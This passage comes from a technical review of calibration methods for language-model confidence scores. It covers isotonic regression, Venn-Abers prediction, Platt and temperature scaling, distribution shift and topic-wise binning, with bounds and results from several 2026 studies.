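Rossellini and colleagues found a way round this in July 2026 and proved the first distribution-free bound on the ECE of isotonic regression on new answers. They bound the error for every possible interval of scores at once, so it no longer matters how the method picks its blocks. There are only about $n^2/2$ intervals that differ in a meaningful way, and covering them all adds just a logarithm to the bound. For $k$ blocks, the ECE is then at most of order

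$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{n}}.$$

Their limit of about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ on the number of blocks turns this into $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$, which goes to zero for every distribution, but very slowly. With the constants in the proof and a 10% failure probability, the bound stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until the calibration set has more than a billion labels. The theorem therefore shows that isotonic regression becomes calibrated in the long run, but it doesn't help choose a sample size.

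The rate improves under the mild assumption that the accuracy curve has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a finite total. Van der Laan and Alaa show that the squared calibration error is then of order $n^{-2/3}$, so the calibration error is of order $n^{-1/3}$. The table compares the rates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Assumption about the accuracy curve | Error shrinks like | Labels needed to halve it |
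|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram with a fixed number of bins | none | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Isotonic regression | bounded variation | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Isotonic regression | none | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |

Rossellini and colleagues think their rate is too pessimistic for independent data. If the number of blocks grows only like $n^{1/3}$, as in their simulations, the formula above again gives the $n^{-1/3}$ rate, up to the logarithmic factor.

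These results concern the average error. Isotonic regression can't have a conditional guarantee with a small margin, because its top block usually outputs exactly 1. If 90% of the answers near the top are right, that output is off by 0.1, though the block is too small to affect the ECE much. This matches the credit card experiment, where isotonic regression did well in the marginal test and failed the conditional one.

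The theorem also applies only to the step function, not to scikit-learn's version with straight lines between blocks.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction adds the new answer to the calibration set and fits isotonic regression twice, once with the answer marked wrong and once with it marked right. The fits give two probabilities that the answer is right, $p_0$ and $p_1$. Vovk and Petej introduced the method in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), after earlier work showed that isotonic regression sometimes gives poorly calibrated results. "Abers" stands for the initials of Ayer, Brunk and their three co-authors on the 1955 paper.

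The table shows the result for three new scores in the running example. The last column combines each pair into one number.

| New score | Isotonic regression | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |

The probability from the fit that used the correct label is perfectly calibrated, at any sample size:

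$$P(Y=1\mid p_Y)=p_Y.$$

To see why, we can add the new answer, with its true label, to the other twelve. Each block's output is the share of its answers that are right. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, any of the thirteen is equally likely to be the new one. So a new answer with an output of 0.75 is a random pick from a group in which 75% are right.

Nobody knows the true label in advance, so nobody can tell which of the two probabilities is calibrated. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore presents them as the ends of an interval that contains a calibrated prediction. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so with an unlucky set, the predictions for all new answers may be off in the same direction.

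The width of the interval shows how much uncertainty the labels leave. van der Laan and Alaa extend the method to any calibrator that gives groups their average label. Their extreme cases show that the guarantee isn't enough by itself. With one bin per answer, the pair is always 0 and 1, which satisfies the theorem but is useless. With one bin for everything, the twelve answers give 0.54 and 0.62 for every new score, a narrow interval that can't separate good answers from bad ones. Isotonic regression lies between these extremes, and its intervals shrink towards a single value as labels accumulate.

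Many applications need one number. A natural choice limits the extra log loss, compared with having used the fit with the correct label, whichever label turns out to be true. Making the two possible losses equal gives

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

This value is never exactly 0 or 1, because the method counts the new answer as wrong in the block that gives $p_0$ and as right in the block that gives $p_1$. It therefore avoids isotonic regression's infinite log loss without an arbitrary limit on the probabilities. But the theorem covers the pair, not the combined value, and *Venn-Abers Predictors* doesn't recommend replacing the pair with that value.

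*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) also points out that, because both fits include the new score, there is no need to decide how to fill the gaps between calibration scores. The pair of probabilities depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores, so a program can compute every possible pair beforehand.

van der Laan and Alaa also allow outcomes other than right and wrong, which would suit a judge who gives marks from 0 to 10. In that case, the method tries every possible mark for the new answer, or often just the lowest and the highest. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, extend the method to outcomes with no upper or lower limit.

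### Measuring the error of a smooth map

A parametric map without a guarantee can still be tested on new labels, but the test can badly underestimate its calibration error. For any set of test bins and any continuous one-to-one map, Kumar and colleagues construct a distribution where the binned calibration error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

Such a distribution could have all its outputs between 0.49 and 0.51, with the model always right at half of them and always wrong at the other half, and the two kinds finely mixed. If all the outputs fall into one test bin, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, so the measured error is 0 even though each output is off by at least 0.49.

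Apart from noise, the binned error is a lower bound on the true error, and splitting the bins brings it closer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet classifier that was right 64.3% of the time. They fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to set the bin edges, and measured the error on 25,000. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer bins. They found a similar result on CIFAR-10.

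Part of such an increase can be noise. With 25,000 test images, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated map an error of about 0.01 with 15 bins and 0.03 with 100. The increase on ImageNet was statistically significant, but a comparison like this is only safe if the estimate removes the noise. For a map with one output per bin, the correction is simple. If a bin has $m$ test labels, output $c$ and accuracy $a$, replace its squared gap with

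$$(c-a)^2-\frac{a(1-a)}{m-1}.$$

The subtracted term estimates how much sampling noise adds to the squared gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction the number of test labels needed grows like $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$. This favours maps with few outputs, since their error can be measured with fairly few labels.

### How much depends on jagged curves

These worst cases need an accuracy curve that jumps between 0 and 1 over tiny changes in the score. It's hard to see why a language model would always be right at a score of 0.4931 and always wrong at 0.4932.

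The assumption behind isotonic regression, that accuracy never falls as the score rises, is enough to exclude such curves. Test an increasing map with $B$ equal-mass bins. If the gap between accuracy and output varies by $R$ within a bin, cancellation can hide at most $R/2$ there. $R$ is at most the rise in accuracy across the bin plus the rise in output. Over all the bins, each of these rises adds up to at most 1, and each bin holds a share $1/B$ of the answers, so

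$$\text{hidden ECE}\le\frac1B\cdot\frac{1+1}{2}=\frac1B.$$

With 50 bins, the true ECE exceeds the binned ECE by at most 0.02, so under the order assumption an ordinary test with a few thousand labels is informative about a smooth map. This result isn't distribution-free because it depends on that assumption, and Kumar and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify smoothness assumptions from data.

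The assumption makes the error measurable but not small, since a formula with the wrong shape stays wrong however many labels are used to fit it. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step because of its guarantees, although smooth maps did better in the *CalArena* benchmark. The impossibility theorem is a reason to test a smooth map, but it doesn't imply that the map will probably fail.

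### The calibration answers must resemble those in use

Every result above assumes that calibration answers and new answers come from the same source. The guarantees for histogram binning and the rates for isotonic regression require independent draws from one distribution. Venn-Abers prediction requires exchangeability, which is slightly weaker but also rules out change over time.

Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of mathematics answers, 60% of them right, and history answers, 90% of them right, so it outputs 0.75. If mathematics makes up 80% of the bin's answers in deployment, the bin's true accuracy is 0.66. Labels from the original mixture would not reveal this drop, however many were collected.

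Gupta and colleagues correct for such a shift by weighting each calibration answer by how much more common its type is in use:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here the weights are 1.6 for mathematics and 0.4 for history, which give the correct weighted average of 0.66. The margin in the theorem grows with the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. That ratio is 4 here, so the margin can be 16 times as wide, and narrowing it back to its original width would take 256 times as many labels. If the weights are themselves estimates, the theorem guarantees only that the error vanishes in the long run, provided the estimates converge to the true weights.

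Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to labels that depend on each other. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, study this problem in models that label each pixel of an image, where neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. They replace the inequality with a bound that accounts for how strongly each pixel influences the others. With that bound, 50 calibration images can be enough, because each contains so many pixels.

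The same thing happens with language models when a calibration set contains several answers to one question, or many questions about one document. In the extreme case, a bin's 265 labels come from 53 questions with five answers each, and the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. The bin then has only 53 independent labels, and with ten bins its margin is 0.22 instead of 0.10.

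Weighting can correct for a new mixture of questions only if the model's accuracy on each type stays the same. If a provider replaces the model behind a service, that accuracy may change, and the calibrator needs new labels.

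## How do the methods compare on language model answers?

Isotonic regression usually beats temperature scaling on language model answers, but it doesn't usually beat Platt scaling. Across three studies from 2026, its ECE was lower than temperature scaling's in 48 of 50 comparisons and lower than Platt scaling's in 9 of 35. The gaps between isotonic regression and Platt scaling are mostly small, and the choice of confidence score can matter more than the choice between the two. Only one of the three studies tested histogram binning, and its results are hard to trust.

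### Mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues tested five open models on GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP. They fitted the calibrators on 7,473 labelled answers for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP, and tested them on another 1,319, 400 and 300 respectively. They corrected three scores: the arithmetic mean of the final answer's token probabilities, their geometric mean, and the True/False self-check.

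Their tables compare isotonic regression with "Platt scaling", a column label that covers both the usual two-parameter Platt map, used for the self-check, and one-parameter temperature scaling, used for the answer-token scores. The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B, using the arithmetic mean for the answer tokens.

| Dataset | Answer tokens, raw | Temperature | Isotonic | Self-check, raw | Platt | Isotonic |
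|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| SVAMP | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

Across the five models, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 cases with the arithmetic mean and in 14 of 15 with the geometric mean. On the self-check, it had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six cases and a higher one in eight, with one tie. Platt scaling's second parameter seems to remove isotonic regression's advantage, but the confidence score also differs between the two comparisons, so these results alone can't show whether the parameter or the score is responsible.

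Many of the individual differences could be due to chance. For the self-check on SVAMP, the 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B runs from 0.029 to 0.093 with isotonic regression and from 0.027 to 0.089 with Platt scaling. The 15 wins out of 15 are stronger evidence than any single difference, although they are not independent because the models all answered the same questions.

Isotonic regression raised the ECE in only one of these 45 cases. The ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's self-check on GSM8K rose from 0.055 to 0.076, despite 7,473 labels. The cause may be that the calibration set consists of GSM8K's public training questions. If the model has seen these questions before, it may be more accurate on them than on the test questions, and isotonic regression would then make every score too high by a similar amount. This would also explain why this model's ECE on GSM8K ended up between 0.074 and 0.076 with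 all three scores.

### Two versions of temperature scaling

The temperature map in the mathematics study differs from the formula $\sigma(\operatorname{logit}(s)/T)$ used so far, which can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. On GSMHard, Llama-3.2-3B was right 26% of the time with an average raw score of 0.98. The formula would therefore leave an ECE of at least about 0.24, but Ma and colleagues report 0.105.

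The temperature must therefore have acted earlier, on the model's logits. The model computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature moves probability from the chosen token to the others, and there are so many others that the chosen token's probability can fall far below one half.

Suppose the chosen token's logit is 25 higher than those of 100,000 equally unlikely alternatives. Its probability at temperature $T$ is

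$$\frac{e^{25/T}}{e^{25/T}+100{,}000}.$$

This is almost exactly 1 at $T=1$, about 0.90 at $T=1.82$ and 0.006 at $T=3.9$. The formula for a single score would give 0.97 at $T=3.9$.

The version that works on logits requires access to them. Verbalized confidence is a single number, so it allows only the weaker version.

### Verbalized confidence on factual questions

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked two small models factual questions, then had them state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99. They fitted four calibrators on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. That gave about 7,100 labels for PopQA (short factual questions), 7,000 for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and 1,800 for NQOpen (questions people typed into Google). The table gives the ECE.

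| Model and dataset | Raw | Isotonic | Histogram | Platt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.008 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.245 |

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than both isotonic regression and histogram binning in all four settings. Temperature scaling did best on MMLU but left a large error elsewhere, because it couldn't bring high scores below one half. Qwen2.5-3B answered only about a fifth of the NQOpen questions correctly, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.304, close to the difference between one half and its accuracy.

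Histogram binning made calibration on MMLU worse, raising the ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. A shortage of labels can't explain the increase, because ten equal-mass bins would each have about 700 labels for fitting and 700 for testing, and chance would then produce an ECE of only about 0.02. A single bin, which would assign every answer the average accuracy, should give an ECE below 0.01.

A difference between the two halves is also a poor explanation. If the model had been much more accurate on one half, Platt scaling should have done badly too, but its ECE was 0.026. The cause is more likely an implementation detail, such as where the bin edges were or how repeated scores were handled, but the paper doesn't describe the bins. Isotonic regression's ECE on PopQA and MMLU is also higher than one would expect with 7,000 labels. The table is therefore good evidence that Platt scaling works on verbalized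 confidence, but only weak evidence against the non-parametric methods.

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied where the overconfidence arises inside the model. In one experiment, they took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B had given with high confidence, replaced them with the correct ones, and then asked for the model's confidence. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the confidence. Substituting a different wrong answer of the same type lowered it almost as much. In these cases, the model's confidence depended on whether the answer was the one it had given and hardly at all on whether it was right, and no calibrator can add that missing information.

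Weakening ten components of the network while the model stated its confidence also reduced the overconfidence directly. This worked well, with an ECE of about 0.02 for Llama on PopQA, but Platt scaling did better in all four settings.

### Ratings of text

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) studies models that rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness or formality. A rating counts as right if it is within a chosen margin of the human rating, such as 10 points.

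Researchers sometimes keep only a model's high-confidence ratings, which can distort their results. In one test, GPT-5-nano rated sentences from US central bank minutes by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The estimated effect of inflation on this stance was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all of the model's ratings. It fell to 0.026 with only the ratings above 90 in confidence.

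Wang and colleagues fitted isotonic regression and Platt, beta and temperature scaling with 1,000 labels per dataset. They used 16 combinations of model and score, from eight models with up to three scores each. The table shows the ECE and then the Brier score for four of these combinations, averaged over nine datasets.

| Model and score | Raw | Isotonic | Platt | Beta | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
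| GPT-5-mini, verbalized | 0.533, 0.485 | 0.026, 0.162 | 0.031, 0.157 | 0.023, 0.160 | 0.256, 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, verbalized | 0.431, 0.419 | 0.030, 0.194 | 0.024, 0.193 | 0.022, 0.193 | 0.212, 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.194, 0.261 | 0.045, 0.214 | 0.032, 0.211 | 0.032, 0.211 | 0.183, 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-check | 0.565, 0.519 | 0.020, 0.170 | 0.029, 0.169 | 0.023, 0.169 | 0.265, 0.251 |

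Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 13 of the 16 combinations. Their Brier scores never differed by more than 0.005, so the choice between them hardly mattered in practice. Beta scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling, with a lower ECE in 11 combinations.

Temperature scaling did much worse. Its Brier score was mostly close to 0.25, the score that a constant confidence of 0.5 gives. On most datasets, fewer than half of the ratings were right, but the raw scores were mostly above 0.5, and temperature scaling could lower them only as far as 0.5.

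Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the scores. They object that the other methods squeeze the scores into a narrow range around the base rate, which they call "resolution collapse". But Platt scaling also preserves the ranking whenever its slope is positive, and a narrow range around the base rate is the correct output if the raw scores do little to distinguish right ratings from wrong ones. Temperature scaling also squeezes the scores, but around the wrong value, and its Brier score was worse than Platt scaling's in all 16 combinations.

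### Why the studies seem to disagree

Grouping the results by the parametric map that isotonic regression was compared with removes most of the disagreement between them. The table counts how often isotonic regression had the lower ECE.

| Scores | Against temperature | Against Platt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, mathematics | 29 of 30 | not tested |
| Self-check, mathematics | not tested | 6 of 15 |
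| Verbalized confidence, factual questions | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Three types of score, ratings of text | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The last two rows matter most because all the maps received the same scores there. The main problem with the raw scores was that they were far too high, and Platt scaling's second parameter can lower them all. Isotonic regression can do this too, but its extra flexibility helps only if the remaining error has a shape that Platt scaling can't fit, and there is little sign of that in these results. Binned ECE is biased towards maps with few outputs, but that would favour isotonic regression, so it can't explain Platt scaling's lead.

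Isotonic regression's lead on the mathematics questions is also smaller when measured by Brier score. For Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSM8K, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.056 and temperature scaling 0.080, but both had a Brier score of 0.134. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression had the lower ECE, 0.077 against 0.131, but temperature scaling had the better Brier score, 0.210 against 0.217. Temperature scaling worked on the logits in that study, so it could lower the scores as far as necessary. It couldn't do that on the ratings of text, where isotonic regression was far ahead on both measures.

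Histogram binning is almost untested on language models in these three studies, and its four results probably reflect a faulty setup. None of the studies tested BBQ or scaling-binning.

### Confidence before answering

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "capability calibration" for how well calibrated these estimates are. A model samples its answers at random, so it may solve the same problem on some attempts and fail on others. They therefore sampled 100 answers per question and compared the confidence with the share that were right. Such estimates could help decide how many attempts to make at each question.

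In tests of three models on seven datasets, isotonic regression improved the Brier score of verbalized confidence in 20 of 21 cases, and that of a self-check in all 21. For the self-check, the model received only the question and predicted whether it could answer it.

The largest improvements came where the models were badly overconfident. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's score for verbalized confidence fell from 0.467 to 0.027. The score got worse only for gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics set MATH, where it rose from 0.019 to 0.022. The raw confidence there was already so good that noise in the fitted map could easily outweigh any improvement.

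These Brier scores are lower than the usual kind because they compare confidence with $\mu$, the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, instead of a single answer's label. As the earlier decomposition of the Brier score shows, this leaves out a term of $\mu(1-\mu)$ for each question. We can calculate the average of that term from a baseline in the same study that draws each confidence at random between 0 and 1. The baseline's expected score on a question is $\frac13-\mu(1-\mu)$, so subtracting its average score from one third gives the average missing term. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics competition, the baseline scored 0.280, so the average missing term is 0.053. Isotonic regression lowered the score against $\mu$ from 0.409 to 0.133, which corresponds to a drop from about 0.46 to 0.19 in the usual Brier score.

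The comparison shows that isotonic regression can repair these scores, but it includes no parametric map, so it doesn't show that Platt scaling would do worse. It also shows that the choice of confidence score matters. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the chance of success from the language model's internal activations. For Olmo-3-7B, the probe did better than the corrected verbalized confidence on all seven datasets, with 0.110 against 0.184 on the trivia set TriviaQA, for example. For gpt-oss-20b, it didn't do better on any of them.

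### When nearly every score is 1

Some token probabilities, such as Qwen3-4B's answer-token scores in the mathematics study, are so close to 1 that they hardly distinguish one answer from another. The ECE of Qwen3-4B's scores very nearly equals the share of wrong answers, which is the value it would have if every score were exactly 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Share wrong | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature | ECE after isotonic |
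|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

On GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the ECE by 74%, but the corrected scores are no more useful than a constant. Their Brier score is 0.217, while assigning every answer the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.701 × 0.299 = 0.210. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures are 0.059 and 0.058. The constant has a slight advantage here because it uses the accuracy on the test answers. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on GSM8K were more informative, with a Brier score of 0.134 after correction, compared with 0.145 for the base rate.

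The same problem appears in Platt scaling's fitted parameters for some of the self-check scores. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K, the slope was 0.054 and the intercept 0.46, so raising the raw score from 0.50 to 0.99 raises the corrected probability only from 0.61 to 0.67. The ECE was just 0.016, but a map this flat can't help much in choosing which answers to check. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the slope was negative, so a higher score got a lower probability, whereas isotonic regression would have returned a constant. The negative slope is probably noise, since the self-check scores there were also nearly all close to 1.

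Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that confidence scores also crowd near 1 outside mathematics. They gave three Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and asked them to judge whether prompts were safe. The confidence score was the probability of the token that stated the decision. The reasoning before that token has usually settled the decision, just as it usually settles the final number in a mathematics answer.

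Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the models more accurate but left these probabilities near 1. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 83.8% with an ECE of 0.148, close to the 0.162 it would have if every score were 1. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples, which trained the model to give its decision without reasoning first, produced a wider spread of scores and an ECE of 0.060, with a lower accuracy of 81.3%. Someone who can retrain the model may therefore gain more by using a few hundred labels to train it than to fit a calibrator.

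Another option is to score the whole response instead of the final answer. Ma and colleagues found that, as Llama-3.1-8B worked through a GSM8K problem, its average token probability tended to rise in responses that ended correctly and fall in those that didn't. The difference at any one token was small, but it built up over the response. The average over the whole response had a Brier score of 0.131 without any correction, slightly better than the 0.134 of the answer-token score after isotonic regression fitted on 7,473 labels.

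### Moving a map to other questions or another model

A calibrator fitted on one dataset or model can make the scores of another much less calibrated. Ma and colleagues fitted calibrators to the answer-token scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then applied them unchanged to other datasets or models. The table shows the change in ECE relative to the uncorrected scores, so negative numbers are improvements.

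| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
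| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Maps fitted on easy questions helped on hard ones because the raw scores there were so high that lowering them at all improved calibration. Calibration was still poor, however, with Llama's ECE on GSMHard falling from 0.622 to 0.413 under the isotonic map from GSM8K, compared with 0.064 under a map fitted on GSMHard itself. Maps fitted on hard questions usually lowered the scores on easy ones too far.

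For Qwen, the isotonic map fitted on GSMHard did harm on GSM8K, but the temperature fitted on GSMHard did not. The isotonic map's average output matches the accuracy on the questions used to fit it, which was only about 70% on GSMHard. A temperature doesn't store that accuracy directly, and Qwen's best temperatures on the two datasets were similar, 4.48 and 3.90. For Llama, however, the temperature fitted on GSMHard did as much harm on GSM8K as the isotonic map.

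The worst failures came from applying maps fitted to Qwen's GSM8K answers to Llama's answers. The isotonic map left an ECE of 0.624 on GSM8K, where Llama's accuracy was 0.824, and 0.150 on GSMHard, where Llama's accuracy was 0.350. Both results are consistent with the map giving every Llama answer a probability of about 0.20. This probably happened because Qwen's scores were even closer to 1 than Llama's. A Llama score of 0.98 would then be lower than almost all the scores used to fit the map, so it would get the output of the lowest block, which may have been fitted to very few answers.

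The temperature map failed even more badly. Qwen's temperature of 3.90 is more than twice Llama's best value of 1.82, and it spread nearly all of the probability over other tokens. The ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, so almost all of the corrected scores were close to 0.

Even the largest improvement in the table seems to be a coincidence. Qwen's isotonic map, fitted on GSMHard, lowered Llama's ECE on that dataset to 0.095. Qwen answered 70% of those questions correctly and Llama only 35%, so a map that carried over Qwen's accuracy would have left an ECE of about 0.35. Instead, Llama's scores again seem to have landed at the low end of the map, whose low outputs happened to suit a model that was mostly wrong. On GSM8K, where Llama was mostly right, the same map raised its ECE from 0.166 to 0.345.

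Ma and colleagues recommend a calibration set that matches both the model and the difficulty of the questions. Someone who wants to reuse an old map can first label about 50 new answers and compare their accuracy with the average corrected score. The standard error of that accuracy would be at most 0.07. The harmful maps here left errors of 0.30 to 0.82, so this check would probably have detected them.

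## Does binning separately by topic or group help?

Binning separately by topic helps if a model's accuracy at the same confidence score differs widely between topics and each topic has enough labels. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that binning this way lowered the Brier score by 7% to 23% compared with ungrouped histogram binning. If topics differ little, the extra bins mostly add noise.

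### One score, two accuracies

Manggala and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers that all have a confidence of 0.8. Two are on one topic and have a 0.6 and a 0.7 chance of being right. The other two are on another topic and have a 0.9 and a 1.0 chance. The four chances average 0.8, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall. But a user who asks only about the first topic gets answers that are right 65% of the time, and a user who asks only about the second gets answers that are right 95% of the time.

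A map that receives only the score must assign all four answers the same confidence. A map that also receives the topic can output 0.65 or 0.95 depending on the topic, which lowers the refinement loss from 0.160 to 0.138.

Separate outputs for each topic also stay correct when the mix of topics changes, while an output shared across topics becomes wrong, as it did for the bin of mathematics and history answers.

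### How the method forms its groups

Questions rarely come with topic labels, so Manggala and colleagues form groups from the text. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns each question and its answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. A kd-tree then splits the embeddings in two at the median of one of these numbers, splits each half at the median of another, and so on. A tree of depth 3 gives eight groups of about equal size. Building the tree doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

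The parts don't always correspond to topics. When a tree of depth 7 split OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one part was about water and another about animals, but the questions in a third seemed to share only their grammatical form.

Each part gets its own histogram with equal-mass bins and a minimum number of labels per bin. For a new answer, the method uses the histogram of the part that contains its embedding. If the embedding lies outside the range the tree covers, the method uses an ungrouped histogram.

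### When splitting a bin pays off

Splitting a bin by topic removes the error from treating different topics alike, but leaves fewer labels for each average. Suppose a bin has $b$ labels, spread equally over $G$ topics. Let $D$ be the standard deviation of the topics' true accuracies and $v$ the average variance of a label within a topic. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{one common output: } D^2+\frac{v}{b},\qquad\text{one output per topic: } \frac{Gv}{b}.$$

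Splitting is therefore better once

$$b>(G-1)\,\frac{v}{D^2}.$$

The table gives this number of labels for a bin with an overall accuracy of 0.8.

| Spread of topic accuracies, $D$ | 2 topics | 4 topics | 16 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 18 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 63 | 189 | 945 |
| 0.03 | 177 | 530 | 2,650 |

The four-answer example has $D=0.15$, so seven labels in the bin would be enough to justify splitting it. With 16 topics and a spread of 0.03, even 2,000 labels in a single bin would be too few.

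### Sharing labels between topics

Manggala and colleagues' second method makes better use of scarce labels by first fitting a curve for every part of the tree at once. For an answer with score $h$ in part $s$, the fitted probability is

$$\sigma\bigl(B_0+U_s+(B_1+V_s)\,h\bigr).$$

All parts share $B_0$ and $B_1$, while $U_s$ and $V_s$ let each part have its own level and slope. This hierarchical model pulls each part's curve towards the common one, most strongly for parts with few labels.

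A simpler case shows how strong the pull is. If we estimate one accuracy per topic at a fixed score, the best weight on a topic's own average is about

$$\frac{n}{n+v/D^2},$$

where $n$ is the topic's number of labels, and the rest of the weight goes to the overall average. With 20 labels and $D=0.15$, the topic's own average gets a weight of 0.77. With $D=0.03$ it gets only 0.10. The hierarchical fit estimates the spread between topics from the data, so nobody has to guess it.

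The method fits the curve on half of the calibration set, then bins the other half separately within each part. As in ordinary scaling-binning, it averages the fitted values in each bin instead of the labels.

### What the guarantee requires

For a calibration set of $N$ labels with at least $b$ per bin, Manggala and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every output in every part is within

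$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2N/(b\alpha)\bigr)}{2(b-1)}}+\nu$$

of the true accuracy. The term $\nu$ allows for imperfect labels. Without it, this is the ungrouped guarantee for histogram binning with $N/b$ bins, the most that $N$ labels can fill.

For a margin of 0.10 with perfect labels, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 labels per bin when $N=1{,}000$, which allows only three bins across all topics. The formula gives 226 labels per bin at $\alpha=0.1$, which allows four. They recommend 400 per bin for 5,000 labels and 500 for 20,000, which allow 12 and 40 bins. A thousand labels can therefore support a guarantee for three topics with one bin each, but not with several confidence levels per topic.

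The theorem also assumes that no two scores are equal, which is rarely true of verbalized confidence. In half the experiments, the models had to choose their confidence from a fixed list of phrases. Breaking ties at random repairs the proof and barely changes the margin, but it has the same drawback as in ungrouped binning. If most answers in a topic have the same stated confidence, one bin for the topic would be better.

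A more serious problem is that $\nu$ compares the average substitute label at each score with the true accuracy across all topics combined. Errors in opposite directions on different topics can therefore cancel, even though the guarantee is supposed to hold for each topic separately.

This fails in the four-answer example if a curve fitted to all topics together gives every answer 0.8 and the method uses these values as labels. The average is exactly right at a score of 0.8, so $\nu=0$, but the outputs are off by 0.15 in both topics, however many labels there are. Tiny random differences between the scores would satisfy the other assumption without changing these errors. The guarantee holds only if $\nu$ bounds the label error within each topic.

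Label errors can easily differ between groups when a language model grades the answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes how models that compare two answers can favour the longer one, the one in a particular position, or one from their own model family. In Manggala and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 checked whether each answer agreed with the reference, so $\nu$ was probably not zero even for plain binning. A sample of human labels could reveal such errors only if it covered each topic.

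### Results on MMLU

Manggala and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral and Gemma, on five datasets. The table shows their results for numerical verbalized confidence on MMLU. The group error is the calibration error measured within each part of the tree. The second figure in each cell is the area under the accuracy-confidence curve, which measures selective answering (higher is better).

| Method | Mistral | Gemma |
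|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.639, 0.255 | 0.636, 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.258, 0.126 | 0.228, 0.137 |
| Histogram binning | 0.352, 0.132 | 0.352, 0.144 |
| Scaling-binning | 0.362, 0.139 | 0.361, 0.133 |
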